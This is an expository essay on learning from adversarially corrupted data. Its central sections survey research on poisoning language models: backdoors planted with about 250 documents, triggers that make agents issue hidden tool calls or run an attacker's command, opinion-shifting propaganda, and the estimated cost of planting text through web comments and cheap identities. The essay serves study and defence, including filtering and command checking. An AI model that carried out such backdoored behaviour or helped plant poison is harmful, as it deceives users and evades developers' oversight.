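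A second argument is that Bayesian reasoning itself relies on adversaries. Its classic defences imagine someone who offers bets to an agent with incoherent beliefs, or trades to an agent with circular preferences, until the agent is certain to have lost money. The reply is that the adversary only illustrates the problem. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays to act on those preferences, pays for a result it could have had for nothing, whoever offers the trades. This reply weakens the historical claim but does not affect the definition of robustness.

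The bound can also apply to the attacker's computing power. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns mathematical statements prices, which serve as probabilities. By definition, no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits against those prices while risking only a limited amount. Hostile traders may outnumber the others, but each can do only limited damage before losing influence.

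Even limited damage may be too much if it comes at the wrong moment, as with the advisers who save their errors for an important day. Under a stricter rule, the learner answers only when all the leading hypotheses agree to within a small margin. If 99 of 100 leading hypotheses are hostile and one is good, every answer the learner gives will be close to the good hypothesis's answer. The hostile hypotheses can no longer mislead the learner by more than that margin, but any one of them can prevent an answer by disagreeing.

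### Future observations or a hidden process

Whether low regret on observed data is a success depends on the learner's target. In the earlier snow example, a robust estimator targets the process without the snow, while a regret-minimizing learner targets the distribution of the data as they come. That distribution is identifiable by definition, so the regret-minimizing learner can succeed even when most of the data come from an attacker, but its success gives no information about the honest process.

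Researchers who work on corrupted bandits disagree about whether regret should count corrupted rewards. Lykouris and colleagues count them in their main definition, but add that they should not count in applications such as spam. Gupta and colleagues go further and write that regret on corrupted rewards is arguably not the "correct" notion for click fraud or fake reviews, since the goal there is to do well on the honest data. *Constrained Online Two-stage Stochastic Optimization* (2023) deliberately measures both the learner and the benchmark on the corrupted sequence. An attacker can still force regret to grow with the number of corruptions, because the benchmark is the best policy for that sequence and not merely the best fixed choice.

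According to Ito, which losses the learner should count depends on where the corruption occurs. If the attacker corrupts the experts' predictions, the learner suffers from the corrupted predictions and should count the resulting losses. If the attacker corrupts only what the learner sees, the learner should count the uncorrupted losses. One of Lykouris and colleagues' examples includes both cases. Building work next door makes a restaurant worse for its customers, but a competitor's fake reviews only make it look worse.

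The same distinction applies to the road example. If hostile drivers really block the motorway on 70% of days and will go on doing so, the app is right to recommend the old road, because customers want to arrive on time and don't care why the motorway is slow. If the attacker only sends false reports while the app is learning, the app will send everyone to a road where they will be late three times as often, as the attacker intended. This second case resembles the corrupted reward channels that Everitt and colleagues studied.

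In an intermediate case, an attacker may cause real delays, but at a different rate once the app is in use. Suppose that on the days he controls, the motorway is late 77% of the time and the old road 3%, as in the reports. The old road is then the better choice only if he controls more than 35% of days in use. A learner trained on data in which the attacker controlled 70% of days would choose the old road, which is correct if his share in use is 40% but wrong if it is 30%. The learner needs to know the attacker's future share, but can't get it from the training data because nothing in them shows whether the attacker will stay.

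A learner that keeps learning after the attacker leaves recovers slowly. After 10,000 days of the original attack, the motorway has 4,000 more reported late days than the other road. If every later report is honest, this gap shrinks by 0.4 late days per day, so it takes another 10,000 days to close. Exponential weights recommends the worse road for nearly all of that time. Its regret over the 20,000 days is still close to zero, because by then each road has been reported late 8,000 times, and so have the learner's choices. A learner that gave recent reports more weight would recover sooner, but it would also give a returning attacker more influence.

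## Whether overall share measures an attacker's power, and how large real attackers are

All the approaches so far measure the attacker by his share of the whole dataset, which can badly understate his power over a single question. In the bridge example, he wrote only 9.1% of all the reports but half of those about the bridge, so the learner could not tell whether crossings were late. An attacker's local share is his share of the data for one kind of input.

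### How a tiny share becomes a majority

Let a be the probability that one of the attacker's documents is of some kind A, and p the probability that an honest document is. His documents of that kind make up εa of all the data, and the honest ones make up (1 − ε)p. By Bayes' rule,

local share = εa / (εa + (1 − ε)p).

The rule is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that a document of kind A is hostile equal the overall odds, ε/(1 − ε), times a/p.

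Suppose an attacker writes 10,000 documents in a collection of one billion, or 0.001% of the total. All of them contain a phrase that honest writers use in one document per 100 million, so about ten honest documents contain it. The attacker has written 99.9% of the documents with the phrase, although honest writers wrote 99.999% of the collection. Eleven documents would have been enough for a majority of those with the phrase.

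| Honest documents containing the phrase | Local share of an attacker with 0.001% of documents |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |

All of this is consistent with the earlier theorems. By Kearns and Li's limit, an attacker with 0.001% of the data can dominate kinds of input that together make up at most about one honest input in 100,000, so a learner tested on honest inputs would still be right nearly every time.

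But the guarantee is an average over honest inputs, and once the system is in use, the attacker may be able to choose the inputs himself and type his rare phrase as often as he likes.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Language models provide the clearest evidence. In pretraining, the first stage of training, they learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, much of it copied from the public web. An attacker who publishes text there may be able to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

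Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and were trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Half received about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received half or twice as many tokens per parameter.

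Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

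The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required a fixed share of 0.0035%, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents for the largest model, or about 155,000 if the required share had been 0.1%.

Souly and colleagues also took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it a different backdoor, which made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the new training data from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen rather than their share. Each example was less effective when many were in the same batch, perhaps because the model needs many separate updates on poisoned data. The number also mattered most in fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training on selected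 examples, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data there from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

These are simple behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the gibberish result does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models. The backdoors were also fragile. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the backdoors that Souly and colleagues inserted during pretraining did not survive post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

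### Does local share explain the result?

Local share is a simple explanation, although this is an interpretation of the experiments. An unusual trigger appears in almost no honest text, so the attacker's local share is close to 100% and stays there however much honest text the developer adds.

Souly and colleagues also mention that larger models may learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. That can't be the whole explanation, because quadrupling the honest text for a model of fixed size also made little difference. The fine-tuning results also fit the local-share account. Those datasets always contained one refusal of a harmful request for every poisoned example, so the attacker's share of the harmful requests stayed at one half while the harmless data grew a hundredfold.

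But local share does not explain why 100 documents failed, since the attacker's local share was near 100% then too. The model also has to be trained on enough examples to learn the behaviour at all, so a complete account needs both the local share and the count.

Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) make the local-share argument themselves in *Poisoning the Genome* and test it on models that learn from DNA sequences. They point out that a competent attacker would never choose "the" as a trigger, because honest text contains too many examples of what normally follows it. Two triggers worked on a model that reads DNA in blocks of six letters, but a third never worked, even when 2% of the training data were poisoned. The third trigger ended in one of the most common blocks in the data, which occurred about 31 million times, compared with about 27,000 poisoned examples. A model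 that reads DNA letter by letter did learn a trigger based on the same biological motif.

The failed trigger complicates the definition of local share. Koilakos and colleagues had removed the complete trigger from the honest data, so the attacker wrote every sequence that contained it. But the model based its prediction mostly on the last block, where the attacker's examples were less than 0.1% of the number of honest ones. Which inputs count as "of one kind" therefore depends on how the learner generalises. An attacker doesn't necessarily need a majority at the level of the last block, since the two triggers that worked did so at only about 0.4%.

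An experiment by Koilakos and colleagues on the gene BRCA1, in which some variants greatly raise the risk of breast cancer, shows the effect of local share in classification. They trained a classifier to separate damaging variants from harmless ones, and reversed the labels in only one region of the gene. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random damaging variant above a random harmless one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

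| Labels reversed in the region | Share of all labels | Score in that region |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.849 |
| 40% | 19% | 0.793 |
| 60% | 29% | 0.732 |
| 80% | 38% | 0.576 |
| 100% | 48% | 0.415 |

With every label in the region reversed, the score there fell below chance, while the score in another region fell only from 0.849 to 0.791. The overall share of 48% does not reflect this difference. The table also shows that reversing a majority of a region's labels is not always enough to push its score below chance. With 60% reversed, the classifier still ranked the region's variants better than chance, presumably because it had learned from honest labels elsewhere in the gene.

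### Harder behaviours need more examples

Later experiments support the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but the number needed varies with the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs intended to make an agent, a model that acts through software tools, issue hidden tool calls. A run succeeded if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the poisoned share. The attacker also needed enough honest data, because without it the model misbehaved even when the trigger was absent, which made the backdoor easy to notice.

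In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), the backdoor made a model begin its answer to an unsafe request with "Sure". Success levelled off at about 50 poisoned examples, largely regardless of dataset size, and common trigger words worked as well as rare ones. This counts against local share as a full explanation, because common words also appear in many honest examples. Local share might still explain the result if the relevant examples are those that combine the word with an unsafe request, which would be much rarer than those containing the word alone.

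A harder test is whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the whole process of turning a model into an agent. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in models of up to 4 billion parameters, using a backdoor that makes the agent run an attacker's command. They gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt and recorded whether any attempt triggered the command.

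| Experiment | Behaviour | Poisoned examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Compliant first word | About 50 | Success levels off |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 100 / 250 | Fails / works |
| *SilentCall* | Hidden tool call | Under 750 / about 1,000 | Never works / often works |
| Hu and colleagues | Running a command, after post-training | 250 / 2,500 | 0% / at most 1.4% of prompts |

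When the attacker controlled about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the training text, the largest model ran the command on 10.5% of prompts if the trigger was a rare string and on 92.7% if it was an ordinary-looking one. Local share alone would not predict this difference, because the rare string does not occur in ordinary text and the attacker's local share was therefore already about as high as it could be.

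The count does not predict the results reliably either. With a rare trigger and 50,000 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked on 20.8% of prompts in a model of 1.7 billion parameters, but on 0.8% in the larger model, which was trained on more clean text. These were single runs, and even runs with the same settings differed widely. Three runs of the largest model with the rare trigger at 0.1% poison gave between 3.8% and 20%. The experiments show that 250 documents is not a universal number, but they are too noisy to establish a new rule.

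An attacker who wants to change a model's opinions, rather than plant a hidden command, has to compete with honest text on the subject. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one well-known company over a rival. A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's company 52.5% of the time. This rose to 63.7% with 0.001% of the training text poisoned, and only to 71.5% with a hundred times as much poison.

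After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, 2 to 3 percentage points of the effect remained. Larger models kept a smaller fraction of the bias. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, however, backdoors grew stronger with model size, even after post-training, so the two studies don't support a single conclusion about models at frontier scale.

### Average quality does depend on overall share

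Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything. For them, the overall share is the right measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with clean ones trained in the same way, and measured how much worse they predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

Δ = Cε^a,

where C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained.

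By a standard argument, the exponent a should be 2. A small share of poison moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε. Near the best parameters for clean data the error curve is flat, so the extra error grows with the square of that movement. Halder and colleagues prove this for smooth problems and conclude that the fractional exponents they observed must come from something non-smooth.

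They suggest this happens because rare, extreme examples carry useful information. Limiting the influence of such examples loses some of that information, but a looser limit gives poisoned examples more influence. In their simplified model, an honest example exceeds size t with probability t^(−q). The exponent is 2 − 2/q if data are plentiful relative to the number of parameters, and q/(q + 2) if the two grow in proportion. For q = 4, reducing the attacker's share tenfold would reduce the damage about 32-fold in the first case and about fivefold in the second. More honest data therefore help against this attacker, as robust statistics would suggest, but may do nothing against a backdoor.

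### What it costs to place text

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, published by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues in 2023, contains the best-known measurement of what an attack costs. Koilakos and colleagues cite its estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of a web-scale dataset for about $60. One method was to buy expired web addresses that a dataset still listed as sources, and another was to edit Wikipedia just before someone copied it. According to Souly and colleagues, the 2023 study estimated that an attacker might alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open collection of training text.

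Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. Buying old web addresses works only against datasets that distribute links rather than text, and Wikipedia makes up just 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer version. An attacker also seems to need much less poison. A 0.27% share of the largest training set in Souly and colleagues' study would contain about 1,700 times as many tokens as their 250 poisoned documents.

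Graf and colleagues estimated how easily an attacker could add text to ordinary web pages through public comments. They examined 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. They simulated the attack without posting anything on real sites.

| Stage | Proportion that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
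| The page passes the developer's filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At this rate, placing 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempts on random pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible for automated software. The estimate relies on one developer's published filters, and it may be too high because some sites block automated comments in ways the archived pages don't show. Advertisements were useless to the attacker because their text does not appear in the extracted pages.

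Filtering helps, but it is difficult because an attack needs so few documents. If 100 poisoned documents are harmless and 250 are not, a developer facing 10,000 has to remove 99% of them to be safe. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page over time. Some developers also have a language model rewrite the training text, which removed gibberish attacks but kept about two thirds of planted claims.

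Two other defences act after training and work without an estimate of the attacker's share. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, since the attack has to end in a command whatever triggered it. The detector in *SilentCall* caught all the hidden tool calls in its test and raised false alarms in 1.73% of harmless cases.

### Cheap identities

In a survey or a reputation system, the attacker's share depends on how many participants he can pretend to be. John Douceur's 2002 paper "The Sybil Attack" argues that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, a system can rule out such fake participants only under unrealistic assumptions, such as nearly equal resources among all participants.

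Suppose there are N honest participants, the attacker has a budget B, and each false identity costs him c. He can buy B/c identities, so his share is

ε = B/(B + cN).

With 1,000 honest drivers and a budget of $500, the attacker has 9% of the accounts if each costs $5, and 83% if each costs 10 cents. He gains a majority when his budget B exceeds cN, where c is the price of an account and N is the number of honest drivers. Whether honest drivers hold the majority therefore depends partly on the price of an account, which the city can influence by checking identities or asking for deposits, as Christiano suggested for his reputation system.

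An attack on a single road costs even less, because the attacker needs a majority only of that road's reviews. If ten honest drivers have reviewed the road, he can outnumber them with eleven accounts, which cost $1.10 at the lower price. Adding thousands of honest reviews of other roads does not raise his costs.

### Networks that write for machines

Some organisations already publish large amounts of slanted text that models may absorb. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) describes the Pravda network, a group of sites linked to Russia. Its material has entered some language editions of Wikipedia, and may then reach training data or the search results that a chatbot consults.

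The number of articles such a network publishes is a poor measure of its influence unless one also knows how much honest text covers the same subjects. Its articles about a major war compete with the world's newspapers, but a few articles about a minor official or a village may be the only source on that subject. Graf and colleagues expect attackers to find it easier to saturate the web in languages with little online text, which is the same effect on a larger scale.

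### Machine-written text is not the same as hostile text

A much larger part of the web now comes from language models. In *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite estimated that machines wrote about half of new English-language articles, after running a commercial detector on a sample from Common Crawl. The estimate covers only new articles, not all text on the web.

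Estimates of this kind depend heavily on the detector's errors. If it flags a fraction f of articles, wrongly flags a fraction u of human ones and misses a fraction v of machine-written ones, the true machine-written share is

(f − u)/(1 − u − v).

Suppose a detector flags half of all articles and misses 10% of the machine-written ones. The true machine-written share is 53% if the detector wrongly flags 5% of human articles, but 43% if it wrongly flags 20%. A detector's error rates on test articles may not hold for the web, where people edit machine drafts and new models keep appearing.

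Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not measure the attacker's share. Suppose a chatbot wrote 50 of 100 journey reports. For 48 of those 50, an honest driver dictated his true time, and for the other two, someone invented the journey. Then ε is 2% for a learner who wants to know how long the journey takes, but 50% for one who wants to know how drivers write, even though hardly anyone meant to deceive him. The detector also would not count a hostile report typed by hand.

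Machine-written text that isn't designed to mislead the learner will rarely resemble a convincing false explanation, so the learner may tolerate far more of it than the worst-case limits allow. It can still do harm, for example when many sites use the same model and repeat the same mistake, because a false claim repeated in thousands of articles looks much like a coordinated attack to the learner.

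### Where a hostile majority is plausible

The attacks in these studies involve tiny fractions of the text used in pretraining, and an attacker with a specific goal has little reason to poison more. The studies provide no evidence that attackers write most of the text, so it is probably reasonable to assume that attackers are small relative to the collection as a whole.

Hostile majorities are more plausible in open channels where messages or accounts cost almost nothing. Spam made up most of the world's email for years. Attackers could also easily supply most of the input to an anonymous online poll with a few hundred honest voters, an abandoned comment section, or a federated learning system that accepts any device.

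Large attacker shares are also plausible within small parts of an otherwise honest dataset, such as the reviews of a new product or the documents that contain a rare phrase. If a dishonest contractor labels all the examples of a certain type, his share of those labels is 100%. Similarly, when an agent reads a web page that belongs to an attacker, the attacker controls every word on the page.
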